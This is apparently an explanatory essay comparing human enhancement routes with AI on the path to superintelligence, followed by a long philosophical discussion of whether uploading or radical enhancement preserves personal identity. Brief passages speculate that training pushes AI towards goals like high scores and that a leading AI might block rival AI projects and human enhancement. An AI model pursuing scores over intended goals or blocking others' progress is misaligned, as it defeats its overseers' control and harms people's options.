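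Whether computing power is an obstacle depends on how detailed the model of the brain must be. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a human brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ calculations a second if a fairly simple model of each neuron were enough. The fastest supercomputers can now do this. If the model also had to include the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, it would take about 10,000 times as many calculations.

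An accurate emulation would be no more intelligent than the original person, but people could copy it, run it faster and experiment on it without surgery. If an emulated researcher ran 100 times as fast as a living one, a ten-year project would take about five weeks. This route has a very slow start, but later improvements could arrive as quickly as new software or chips. Whether the emulation would be the same person as the one whose brain was scanned is a separate question.

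### People working with AI

Most people who want to be more capable today use AI without an implant. Vinge included this among the routes to the singularity. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments.

In 2005 a team of two American amateurs and three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against grandmasters who were also using computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust in which position. But chess programs kept improving, and a person who overrules one of today's best programs during a game usually makes its play worse.

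A similar pattern appears in other tasks. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better. The losses were largest in tasks that involved choosing between options, and there were signs of a gain in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

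In a separate trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who used GPT-4 to diagnose difficult cases had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had access to the better diagnoses but often didn't follow them.

Teams of people and AI get harder to justify as AI improves. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and a person changes ten of its answers. If the AI had 70 right, and the person corrects six mistakes but makes four right answers wrong, the team gets 72. If a better AI had 95 right, then even if the person corrects three of its five mistakes, the other seven changes make right answers wrong and the team gets 91. The team beats the AI alone only if more than half of the person's changes are right, which becomes more difficult as mistakes become rarer and less obvious.

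These studies used AI that is now several years old, and they mostly tested short tasks with clear answers. The case for human-AI teams is stronger in long, open-ended work. In Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work, a competent supervisor would probably have noticed the mistake that ruined GPT-6 Astra's experiment. A mathematician also took part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People still seem to add most when they choose the problem, explain what they want and check whether the result is useful. If AI becomes better at these things, the lesson from chess will apply to them too.

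Of the routes people can use now, working with an AI assistant improves most often, because everyone gets a more capable assistant whenever a company releases a new model. But the person doesn't improve at the same rate. The tasks that people still do themselves limit how fast the team can finish, however capable the AI becomes. People can raise that limit only by handing over more of those tasks, and if they hand over all of them, the AI is working alone.

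### The limit set by a biological core

Chalmers accepts that an enhanced person might find further enhancements that ordinary people couldn't, and that this could start an intelligence explosion. But he argues that as long as an enhanced mind relies on a biological core, the speed of biological processes will limit it, and the structure of the brain may limit it too. Systems without such a core don't have these limits, so beyond some point they will probably be faster and more intelligent. He therefore suspects that enhancing a biological brain is at best a first stage.

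Neurons limit how fast a human mind can run. A neuron can fire a few hundred times a second at most, while a computer chip performs billions of steps a second. Signals in the brain's fastest nerve fibres travel at about 100 metres a second, roughly a millionth of the speed of signals in a cable. The brain makes up for much of this by doing a huge number of things at once, which is why it can still beat a faster computer at some tasks. But engineers can also build computers that do many things at once, and those computers can be larger than a brain.

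One reply is that the living brain needn't hold back the rest of the system, because an implant could do most of the thinking at machine speed and consult the brain only occasionally. This works if the machine rarely has to wait. Suppose the machine needs one second for a problem and then waits ten seconds for the person's approval. Making the machine a thousand times faster would reduce the total from eleven seconds to just over ten. If the machine doesn't wait, the brain no longer limits its speed, but there is then little reason to call the result an enhanced human mind.

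Chalmers's argument also doesn't establish how intelligent a biological brain could become. If Shulman and Bostrom's figures for repeated selection were right, a purely biological brain could be much more intelligent than that of any human who has ever lived, and a few thousand people with such brains might make discoveries that nobody else could. A first stage of biological enhancement could therefore matter a great deal if AI progress stopped or slowed for several decades, but it would matter much less if superintelligent AI arrived before the first selected children finished school.

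Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks people will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run. They could replace the brain's parts gradually, or scan the brain, load the scan into a computer and enhance it there. Both methods require knowledge that is still missing for brain emulation. Gradual replacement also requires artificial parts that can take over from living neurons without interrupting the rest of the brain.

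The table compares these routes with AI. It lists gains in different units because no single scale covers both a child's IQ and the length of task a model can complete, but the generation times are directly comparable.

| Route | State in late 2026 | Time per generation | Gain per generation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | On sale in the US | 25–30 years | About 3–7 IQ points from ten embryos | About 11.5 points per generation from ten embryos, even with a score that explains half of IQ variation |
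| Iterated embryo selection | Not yet possible in humans | Perhaps six months per round, then about 25 years for the child to grow up | At most about 13 IQ points per round, in theory | Possibly more than 100 IQ points in total, within the limits of a living brain |
| Gene editing | Laboratory research only | 25–30 years | Unknown for intelligence | Unknown, within the limits of a living brain |
| Brain implants | Trials in small numbers of patients | Years for implants, weeks for software | None shown in healthy people | Speed of the living brain, wherever the system has to wait for it |
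| Brain emulation | Complete maps of insect brains, no human emulation | Decades to the first, then possibly months | More speed and more copies, not automatically more intelligence | Computing power, and the design of the human brain until someone improves it |
| People with AI tools | In everyday use | Months | Large in some work, but mostly from the AI | The share of the work that people still do |
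| AI | Ahead of people in some fields, behind in others | Months | Time horizon on software tasks doubling about every 3.6 months | Unknown, but physical limits apply |

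## Would enhanced humans and AI end up at the same point?

Enhanced humans and AI would probably not end up at the same point unless the humans eventually gave up their biological brains. At present speeds, AI would also reach that point decades earlier, so it could strongly influence whether people followed.

People who expect the enhancement routes to converge can mean that the routes lead to the same level of ability, to the same kind of mind, or to superintelligence at about the same date. Each of these claims can be true without the others. Two minds could score the same on every test but want opposite things, and two identical minds could appear a century apart.

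### One event, a merger or a biological explosion

Vinge describes AI, computer networks, implants and biology as four routes to a single breakthrough, the creation of minds more intelligent than any human. He sees the number of routes as a further reason to expect the breakthrough. Four independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, would give a 76% chance that at least one succeeded, but his routes aren't independent. He points out that three of them depend largely on better computer hardware, so one obstacle could block all three. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he added a fifth route, the spread of computing through many small connected devices, which also depends on hardware.

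The weakest part of Vinge's view is the idea that every route leads to the same event. An AI that engineers can copy in minutes and a genetically enhanced adult would both count as the breakthrough he describes, but the AI could have a million copies at work before the adult had trained one colleague. Vinge partly concedes this when he compares the singularity to an avalanche that people can't prevent but whose start they can influence. If the start affects the result, different routes could lead to different results.

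Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines gradually. Implants, and later microscopic robots inside the brain, would add computing power to living neurons. The biological part of each mind would stay about the same while the artificial part grew exponentially. If the two parts started out equal and the artificial part doubled every year, the biological part would supply only about 0.1% of the mind's capacity after ten years. Kurzweil thinks the resulting intelligence will still represent human civilisation.

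If such a merger happened, enhanced humans and AI would converge because there would no longer be two groups. The connection between brain and machine is doubtful, though. The neuroscientist David Linden argues that the brain has too little free space for tiny robots to move, and that Kurzweil mistakes exponential growth in brain data for growth in understanding. It might also be more accurate to call a mind that was 99.9% artificial an AI with a small human component.

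*Humanity's Next Leap* quotes Sam Altman's 2017 guess that people would either work out how to merge successfully with AI or serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software.) A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, describes a possibility in between, in which people enhance themselves with the same technology as AI and let AI manage the process, but remain inferior to it.

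In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) expects biological humans to drive their own improvement. He thinks the gains from choosing and editing embryos would build up over hundreds or even thousands of years, too slowly to count as an explosion. He puts more hope in adults who edit the genes in their own cells, using AI built for narrow tasks to simulate each change first. The changes would make them more intelligent, so they could design better changes and software, and repeat the process. They might also grow extra neurons from stem cells and enlarge their skulls to hold them.

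Pearce calls this a symbiosis with AI and contrasts it with a future in which machines replace people. He also rejects Kurzweil's digital future, because he thinks digital computers aren't conscious and the fullest kind of superintelligence requires consciousness. He lists six components of this superintelligence, including the ability to see things from another mind's point of view and to tell the important from the trivial. He thinks faster computers clearly improve only one of the six, the abstract reasoning that IQ tests measure. He suspects the brain relies on quantum effects to combine sights and sounds into a single experience, but admits this is not a mainstream view.

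A blogger who reviewed the collection by Eden and colleagues that includes Pearce's essay found it unclear how a lack of consciousness would limit AI. It might make AI worse at predicting people or stop it from caring about its goals, but neither is obviously much of an obstacle. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without, as far as anyone knows, caring about chess. AI models in 2026 have trouble picking out what matters in a piece of research, but nobody has shown that a lack of consciousness is the cause.

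The slowest step in Pearce's loop is finding out whether a change has worked. He gives the example of mice that Joe Tsien and colleagues bred with extra copies of a gene involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person making the same change and adding a second one to dull the pain. He concedes that the complications soon multiply. Ten edits can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred edits in 4,950.

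Pearce also accepts that proper human trials would take decades, and expects enthusiasts to experiment on themselves without such trials. Self-experimentation would save time on paperwork and recruitment, but people would still have to wait for the effects to appear. Simulations could shorten the wait only if they were accurate enough to replace the experiment, and nobody can yet simulate a human brain that well.

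### Would they reach the same level?

The best argument that enhanced humans and AI would reach the same level of capability comes from physics. Physical laws limit how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can do. If both kept improving until they reached that limit, they would end at the same level.

Even then, enhanced humans and AI could stay far apart for a long time. Suppose people score 100 today, the physical limit is 100,000, AI doubles its score every year and enhanced humans double theirs every ten years.

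| Year | AI | Enhanced humans | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 5 | 3,200 | 141 | 23 times |
| 10 | 100,000 | 200 | 500 times |
| 50 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 31 times |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |

Enhanced humans and AI both reach the limit, but AI is at least 30 times as capable for about 45 years. Reaching equality after a century would do little to help people who had to live through that period.

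Because the limit applies to each unit of matter and energy, a mind with more of both could also become more intelligent. Ord notes that the galaxy has about 200 billion stars, and that a superintelligence spread across it might be more intelligent than one confined to the solar system. In a 2025 talk about relieving suffering on other planets, Pearce argued that only digital AI could do this, because missions with biological humans were almost certainly infeasible. If he is right, AI could eventually use far more resources than any biological mind.

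An intelligence explosion might also stop well short of what physics allows, because of flaws in the AI that started it or, as Ord suggests, because the system becomes harder to manage as it grows larger and more complex. Suppose an AI improves itself by adding parts, and any two parts might interfere with each other. Ten times as many parts would mean about a hundred times as many pairs to check. Checking could eventually take up all the AI's effort, even though it could have improved further with a simpler design.

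Two AI projects could therefore stop at different levels even if they used the same hardware. Human enhancement could even end at a higher level than AI, despite being slower. Ord points out that much recent progress relies on training AI with answers that a computer can check, and that progress may level off where answers can't be checked this way. Enhanced humans with better judgement might eventually overtake an AI that stalled for this reason, although they could also use their judgement to fix the AI.

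Step-by-step improvement could also leave a mind stuck at a local maximum, like a walker on top of a low hill who would have to go down before climbing a nearby mountain. The human brain may be in this position. A baby with a much larger head would be harder to deliver, so evolution couldn't just keep enlarging the brain.

Chalmers doubts that local maxima would hold improvement back for long. Minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a design is stuck only if none of those changes would improve it. Even if 99% of possible changes made a design worse, the chance that a thousand independent changes all did so would be about 1 in 23,000. Designers can also jump to a very different design, which he calls "hill-leaping". Evolution can't do this, because every creature along the way has to survive and reproduce.

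Leaping to a radically different design is much easier for AI engineers than for people who edit human genes. An engineer can test a new design and delete it the same day if it fails. Anyone who tries a radically new design for a human brain creates a person who has to live with it, and may wait decades to learn whether it works. Biological enhancement is therefore more likely to stay close to the design that evolution produced. People could escape this limit and reach AI's level by replacing their brains with computers, but that would make them a form of AI.

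### Would they be the same kind of mind?

Equally intelligent minds could still have very different values. Chalmers divides future AI into human-based systems, which are enhanced or emulated people, and systems that engineers design without copying a human. He expects human-based systems to start with the basic values of the people they come from. They would also inherit human flaws, but people at least understand those.

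Even human-based minds could come to value different things. An emulated person who wants to survive, as most people do, might come to care more about emulations than about biological humans. The differences would grow if designers made many copies of one person or adjusted a copy's values after starting it up.

Whether AI would come to share human values depends partly on whether reason shapes values, which philosophers have long disputed. David Hume held that values are independent of rationality, so a mind with any degree of intelligence and rationality could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

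If Hume was right, more intelligence wouldn't bring the values of enhanced humans and AI closer together. Enhanced people could keep all their human goals, including selfish and cruel ones, and get better at achieving them. An AI could do the same with whatever goals its training had given it. The two would share values only if designers managed to give AI human ones.

If Kant was right that rationality leads to morality, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, enhanced humans and AI would both revise their values as they became more intelligent. They might arrive at the same morality from different starting points. Designers would find it harder to fix an AI's values in advance, but would have less need to. Enhanced people might also abandon values people cherish today. Chalmers warns that Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, which an intelligent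 machine could lack.

Deep Blue is evidence for Hume's view, at least for simple systems. If a programmer had reversed its goal, it could have used the same search to lose just as skilfully. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view too, but he points out that an AI's goals need not be separate from its reasoning, and that people's may not be either. Large neural networks have no single place where engineers can read or replace a goal, so Deep Blue isn't a reliable guide to them.

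Even if reason narrows the range of values, it may leave many possibilities. Suppose it requires only consistency, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Ten options form 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion ways to choose a favourite in every pair. Consistency rules out nearly all of these but still leaves 3.6 million rankings. For all intelligent minds to agree, reason would have to support particular goals over others, and Hume denied that it can.

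People with mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition, may feel pain when they see someone else get hurt. Pearce thinks a superintelligence with a stronger form of this ability couldn't wantonly hurt anyone, because it would feel the victim's pain as its own. He considers failing to grasp another mind's suffering a gap in knowledge that greater intelligence would fill. An unconscious AI could never fill that gap, so on his view enhanced humans would become kind, but AI might not.

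This makes kindness depend on a reaction that enhanced people could change. Anyone able to edit their own brain could switch off the pain, and someone who left it on could still get relief by avoiding people who suffer. Pearce himself sees unmodified human nature, with its history of war, as the biggest underlying threat to the future of conscious life. If he is right, minds based on human ones could be dangerous even though their flaws are familiar.

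Today's AI models don't fit neatly into either of Chalmers's groups. Engineers don't copy them from a brain, but they do train them on enormous amounts of human writing. The models therefore contain a lot of information about human values. That doesn't mean their goals match those values, and later training can push them towards other goals, such as getting high scores.

Shared values would also have to last through many generations. Reaching superintelligence through steady 10% gains would take 49 generations. If each generation passed on, say, 99% of its values, only 61% of the original values would remain by then. Chalmers suggests that values might be lost in a crisis, if an AI had to build a more powerful successor immediately, without time to get the successor's values right.

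Competition could make surviving minds more alike, whatever values they started with. If people who replaced part of their brains with faster artificial parts did better work, their colleagues would be under pressure to do the same, and then to replace more. Vinge expects a similar pressure on AI. He thinks rules strict enough to make an AI safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would favour AIs with fewer rules.

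How quickly this happened would depend on how quickly minds reproduced. If two types of mind start out equally common and one produces 1% more copies per generation, it will outnumber the other by 100 to 1 after 463 generations. That is about 15 months if a generation takes a day, as it might for software, but more than 11,000 years with human generations of 25 years.

Competition favours only the traits that affect success. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both have to swim fast, yet dolphins still breathe air. Surviving minds might likewise all be good at getting energy but differ in every trait that doesn't affect how well they get it. Different kinds of work would also favour different minds. Vinge imagines a post-human world that still has uses for minds of roughly human ability. Some would be more like whales than humans, and others would be very human but so devoted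 to one task that people today would consider them mentally ill.

### Would they arrive at the same date?

Left to themselves, AI and human enhancement would almost certainly not reach superintelligence at the same time. If a generation of AI takes six months, AI would go through fifty generations in 25 years, while embryo selection would go through only one. If each generation of AI is 10% better than the one before, AI would become about 117 times as capable over those 25 years, though nobody knows whether such gains would continue for that long.

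A biological route could come first only if AI stalled, or if companies and governments held it back for several decades. Enhanced people would then be better at building AI than anyone is today. Emulated people might be better still, and Chalmers thinks that running them on faster hardware or in large groups could greatly shorten the path to AI+. They might all agree not to build it, but Vinge doubts such a ban can work, because every advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever breaks the ban.

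If AI came first, it could speed up the other routes, but by very different amounts. If iterated embryo selection needed ten more years of research, five years of selection in the laboratory and 25 years for the child to grow up, making the research ten times as fast would cut the total only from 40 years to 31. Brain emulation doesn't require waiting for a child to grow up, so if it needed 40 years of research and AI could speed up all of it tenfold, it would arrive in four. Pearce's gene editing in adults would fall in between, because people would still have to wait for each change to take effect.

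AI could therefore bring emulated people to superintelligence within a few years of its own arrival, while people with living brains might take much longer. This possibility is the strongest reason to treat several routes as one event, but it would happen only if somebody chose to bring it about. An AI already more capable than people wouldn't need enhanced humans to keep improving. Chalmers suggests that AI+ systems might enhance people because their designers had given them that goal.

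The first to arrive could also stop the others. Ord warns that AI which improves itself could widen the gap between the leader and a rival only a few months behind. If ability doubles every year, a rival three months behind is 84% as capable as the leader. If it doubles every month, the rival is 12.5% as capable. A leader that far ahead might be able to block others' progress, including human enhancement. Chalmers raises the possibility that AI+ systems could prevent the creation of more intelligent successors, so other AI projects might be blocked too.

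Even if nobody blocked human enhancement, AI could remove one of the main reasons for it. Parents would have less reason to pay for a child who might become a brilliant scientist if AI already did nearly all the science. But people still learn chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades, and some would want to understand a proof themselves even if an AI had found it first. Much of what Pearce hopes for is also unrelated to competing with machines, since people who edited their genes to reduce their suffering would benefit however intelligent AI became.

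## Would a radically enhanced person still be the same person?

A radically enhanced person would probably still be the same person if the changes came gradually and each stage kept most of the memories, intentions and character of the one before. It is much more doubtful that a person would survive having their brain replaced with a computer. In a 2020 survey, most philosophers who answered a question about this said the person would die.

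Survival may not be the most important question, though. Someone could survive every step of an enhancement and lose all interest in the people and projects they had wanted more time for.

### Being exactly alike and being the same person

Two new copies of a novel are exactly alike, but if you burn one, the other is still on the shelf. Philosophers call exact likeness qualitative identity. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, and people usually have this in mind when they ask whether they will survive.

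Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kind of experiences. If someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin lived on, and the twin's survival would be only some consolation. So being exactly like a person isn't enough to be that person. It isn't necessary either, since a woman of sixty is the same person she was at six, despite being very different.

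Most philosophers therefore think survival requires some kind of continuity, but they disagree about which kind. The table compares the main theories.

| Theory | What survival requires | Scanning a brain into a computer and destroying it | Keeping the brain but greatly changing the mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same living brain or body | Death | Survival |
| Psychological | A chain of memories, intentions and character | Survival, if the copy is conscious | Survival, if each stage keeps enough of the last |
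| Closest-continuer | Being the later individual most closely related to the original, and closely enough | Survival, if no closer candidate exists | Survival, unless the change is too great |
| Further-fact | Something beyond all the physical and psychological facts, such as the same soul | Unknown | Unknown |

The simplest psychological theory, that you are whoever you remember being, leads to a contradiction. The philosopher Thomas Reid showed this in 1785 with a story that Schneider (2008) retells in *Future Minds*. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. The officer becomes a general, who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. According to the theory, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy isn't the general. Yet if A is B and B is C, then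 A is C.

The usual fix is to require only overlapping links of memory. The general counts as the same person as the boy because he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy. Modern versions add links of intention, belief and character.

### Copying Dave without destroying him

If uploading ever becomes feasible, the first methods may destroy the brain to scan it. A more advanced scanner might read a living brain without harming it. Chalmers uses the harmless method to argue that destructive uploading kills the person.

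Suppose that yesterday a scanner copied Dave's brain into a computer and left Dave unhurt. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave still owns Dave's house, because BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
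3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because the computer does the same thing in both cases, and the only difference is what happens to a body somewhere else. Schneider uses the same reasoning to argue that a person wouldn't survive being scanned, destroyed and rebuilt on another planet.

Anyone who thinks destructive uploading is survival has to reject one of the premises. A closest-continuer theorist rejects the second. BioDave is the closest continuer while he is alive, but DigiDave becomes the closest continuer if the scan destroys BioDave. The drawback of this reply is that whether Dave survives as DigiDave depends on events that don't affect DigiDave at all. An identical DigiDave in the same computer would be Dave if the scanner worked properly, but a new person if a fault left the old brain alive.

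Rejecting the first premise is harder. If DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive, then BioDave must be Dave too, because his claim to be Dave is at least as good. BioDave and DigiDave would then be the same person. But BioDave could be asleep while DigiDave was awake and reading, and one person can't be asleep and awake at once.

### Replacing one percent a month

Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. After 100 months, none of the original brain remains.

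1. For every month, Dave at the end of the month is the same person as Dave at the start.
2. If that is true of all 100 months, then Dave at the end of the process is the original Dave.
3. So Dave at the end of the process is the original Dave.

The second premise follows from the rule about A, B and C. A critic who rejects the first has to say that replacing some particular 1% of the brain turns Dave into somebody else. If that sounds possible, the surgeons can use smaller pieces, down to single neurons. The critic would then have to say that losing one neuron can end a person, even though people lose neurons all the time.

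This argument has the same form as a famous bad one. Removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, so a single grain must still be a heap. Many small steps can make a large difference even when no single step does. A critic can therefore say that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave slowly dies over the 100 months. Chalmers replies that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so this view might mean that everyone is slowly dying too. A biological theorist could answer that living tissue renewing itself is different from a machine replacing it, but would need to explain why the difference matters if Dave never notices it.

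Dave could also stay awake throughout. If replacing a few neurons never interrupts his consciousness, he has a single stream of experience from beginning to end. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a single stream could start with one person and finish with another.

The surgeons could then work faster, taking hours instead of months, then minutes, then seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive an instant replacement. But an instant replacement is destructive uploading, which is death according to the BioDave argument, so the two arguments can't both be right.

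Chalmers thinks the best way to resist this last step is to argue that the intermediate stages matter. Most people would say a ship is still the same ship after a crew replaces its planks one at a time, whereas an exact copy built from new timber is a new ship. The philosopher Barry Dainton similarly holds that gradual uploading preserves a person because it preserves a stream of consciousness, or at least the capacity for one, while destructive uploading doesn't.

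Schneider and Joseph Corabi object to gradual uploading too. They argue that if it preserves a stream of consciousness, then someone could duplicate the stream by gradually uploading the same person to two places. Chalmers replies that each new part has to work together with the rest of Dave's brain, so two sets of parts that both did so would belong to one larger system. They would become two people only if someone later separated them. That would raise a real puzzle about dividing people, but the puzzle exists even without computers.

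Chalmers is fairly confident that gradual uploading is survival. He leans towards thinking that destructive uploading is too, but would hesitate before trying it.

### Parfit on what matters

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made famous a puzzle about dividing people. Suppose a surgeon separates the two halves of a brain and puts each in a separate body. Each half works well enough alone, and both patients wake up remembering the same childhood. They can't both be the original person, because they are two people and the original was one. There is also no reason to choose one patient over the other. So it seems that the original is neither of them, although the original would have seemed clearly to survive if only one half had been transplanted.

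Parfit concluded that what matters is the psychological relation the original has to each patient, not numerical identity, and that having that relation to two people is hardly as bad as having it to no one. Dave could likewise survive as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. If Parfit is right, someone could accept the whole BioDave argument and still consent to destructive uploading, because the conclusion that DigiDave "is not Dave" would not mean that Dave had lost anything important.

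Chalmers considers this the best reply to the BioDave argument, but it makes it harder to decide who owns Dave's property and who is bound by his promises. If Dave survives equally well as both BioDave and DigiDave, it is unclear why BioDave should keep the house.

People usually care about their own futures because they believe there is a deep fact about who will experience them. Chalmers doubts that there is. He suspects that without such a fact, people have no special reason to care about their future selves, though they may have other reasons, such as wanting their projects finished. He admits that he can't stop caring himself. On this view, uploading would be as good as ordinary survival for anyone who came to care about their uploaded self in the same way, but mostly because ordinary survival matters less than people think.

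### Whether the copy would be conscious

All this assumes that DigiDave has experiences. If the computer behaved exactly like Dave but felt nothing, it would not be a person, so Dave could not survive as DigiDave.

Chalmers argues that a good enough copy would be conscious, using the same gradual replacement. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron did, so Dave's behaviour never changes. At every stage he says that he feels fine. There are three things that could happen to his consciousness along the way:

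- It could vanish suddenly. One tiny chip would then make the difference between a full mental life and none.
- It could fade. Dave might then see only in black and white while describing a red sunset and believing every word.
- It could stay as it was.

Chalmers finds the first two very hard to believe, so he accepts the third. He concedes that nobody knows how a computer could be conscious, but adds that nobody knows how a brain can be either.

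Those who hold a biological theory of consciousness disagree, because they think only living things can have experiences. David Pearce also denies that digital computers are conscious. Schneider told Nautilus that if you tried to upload yourself, "You wouldn't be conscious, and it wouldn't be you."

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, are more cautious and leave open whether AI can be conscious. They describe a test, devised by Schneider, in which doctors would put a chip in place of tissue in a part of the brain that produces conscious experience, then ask the patient whether any of that experience was gone. The test could expose a chip that worked badly. It couldn't settle Chalmers's case, because his chips copy every output of the neurons, including the signals that make Dave speak, so Dave would report no change whether or not his experience had changed.

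### What philosophers believe

In 2009 David Bourget and Chalmers asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a larger survey in 2020, they repeated the question and added one about replacing a brain with a digital emulation (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*).

| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
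|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransportation, 2009 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Teletransportation, 2020 | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Uploading, 2020 | 28% | 54% | 18% |

The first two rows don't show that philosophers changed their minds, because the 2009 survey covered 99 selected departments and counted people who skipped the question, while the 2020 figures exclude them and cover a much wider group. The two 2020 questions are safer to compare, although fewer people answered the one on uploading. More philosophers think uploading is fatal than think the teletransporter is, probably because only the teletransporter gives you a new living brain.

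In 2020, 44% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the psychological theory of identity, the most popular account, compared with 19% for the biological theory. Supporters of the psychological theory should regard uploading as survival if the upload is conscious, yet only 28% of respondents regarded uploading as survival. Doubts about consciousness may explain much of this gap, since only 39% thought that any future AI systems would be conscious.

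Respondents also weren't told whether the replacement would happen all at once or over 100 months, so many who answered "death" might accept Chalmers's argument for the gradual method. Philosophers disagree so much about this that the survey is better evidence of uncertainty than of which view is right.

### Keeping the brain and changing the mind

The uploading debate usually assumes that the mind stays the same while the brain changes. With enhancement, someone might instead keep a living brain throughout but end up with a very different memory, character and set of abilities.

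For a biological theorist, this person plainly survives, even if they remember nothing of their old life. The question is harder for psychological theorists. Schneider thinks it is a serious problem for transhumanists, who want to use technology to go far beyond human limits and mostly hold a psychological theory. They can easily say that a person would survive having tiny robots repair their ageing cells, but not a procedure that erased all memory of their childhood. Schneider points out, however, that many enhancements fall in between, such as deleting a few bad chess habits, forgetting a painful relationship, adding a chip for short-term memory or acquiring a bat's sense of echolocation. Becoming superintelligent could involve dozens of such changes, and nobody has a rule for telling which ones a person would survive.

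Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which over five years enhances all the customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud. Buying it makes sense only if the customer will still exist to enjoy the result. An essential property is one that a thing can't lose without ceasing to exist, so a customer who gives one up for greater intelligence has in effect committed suicide. Because philosophers have argued for centuries about which properties are essential to a person, Turner and Schneider conclude that nobody knows whether Merge would extend a life or end it.

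Schneider told TNW (2019) that replacing parts of the brain with a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact." But it is hard to say where to stop, because any limit, such as 15% or 75% of the neurons, looks arbitrary.

In 2008 she made a stronger argument. A person whose neurons have all been replaced with artificial ones consists entirely of new matter, just like a duplicate on another planet. The duplicate isn't the original person, so she concluded that the rebuilt person isn't either. But the duplicate came into existence all at once, while each artificial neuron joined a working brain and became part of it. And replacing a person's matter can't alone end their existence, because, as Ray Kurzweil points out, living neurons regularly replace their molecules. So the stronger argument fails, but the uncertainty about Merge remains.

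The best reply to that uncertainty is that refusing to enhance can also be risky. Someone who is about to die of old age has little to lose from a procedure they might survive. A healthy person of thirty has much more to lose and can wait for better evidence. Turner and Schneider want regulators to require companies to tell customers about the dispute over identity, as drug companies have to disclose side effects. They also provisionally recommend biological enhancements over ones that replace brain tissue. That recommendation is sensible if the biological theory is true, but it gives less protection if the psychological theory is true, because a drug that erased someone's memories would leave the living brain in place.

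### Forty-nine small steps

Suppose a woman enhances herself in rounds. Each round raises her ability by 10% and preserves a random 95% of her memories, values and habits. No single round seems dangerous. After the 49th, she is a superintelligence, over 100 times as able as when she started.

| Round | Ability | Kept from the round before | Kept from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | | 100% |
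| 1 | 110 | 95% | 95% |
| 14 | 380 | 95% | 49% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 95% | 21% |
| 49 | 10,672 | 95% | 8% |

If survival requires only a chain of strong links, she survives all 49 rounds, just as the general is still the boy. Parfit distinguished this chain from direct links between two stages of a life, such as a memory that both share. Direct links come in degrees, and he thought they mattered too. By that measure, only 8% of what mattered in her original self is left. She may therefore be the same person but have lost most of what made her want to survive.

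Ordinary life has a similar effect. If an unenhanced person keeps 97% of their memories, values and habits each year, the share falls to 8% after about 82 years. With two rounds of enhancement a year, the enhanced woman reaches 8% in less than 25 years. Few people would deny that an 82-year-old is the same person they were as a baby, so it would be odd to deny, merely because she changed faster, that the enhanced woman has survived.

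These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how to measure how much of a character survives a change. But the example suggests a precaution. If she protected the fifth of herself she cared about most, such as her love for her children, and let only the rest change, 26% of the original would remain after 49 rounds instead of 8% and, more importantly, would include the part she had chosen to protect.

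A person could also lose touch with her old self without forgetting anything. If she kept every memory but her mind grew by 10% with each round of enhancement, her original memories and interests would make up less than 1% of it by the end. She could recall her wedding perfectly and find that it no longer meant much to her.

### What radical enhancement might cost

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks losses like these are a good reason to refuse radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond what humans can reach now. He accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to current human limits. The website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, stresses that Agar claims only that radical enhancement could undermine identity, and that people would be wise to avoid the risk.

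Part of Agar's case, as summarised in Brennan's *Weak transhumanism* (2023), is that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant, so they would think about them less and gradually forget them. This is plausible but speculative. A critical review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that an enhancement could just as well strengthen old memories.

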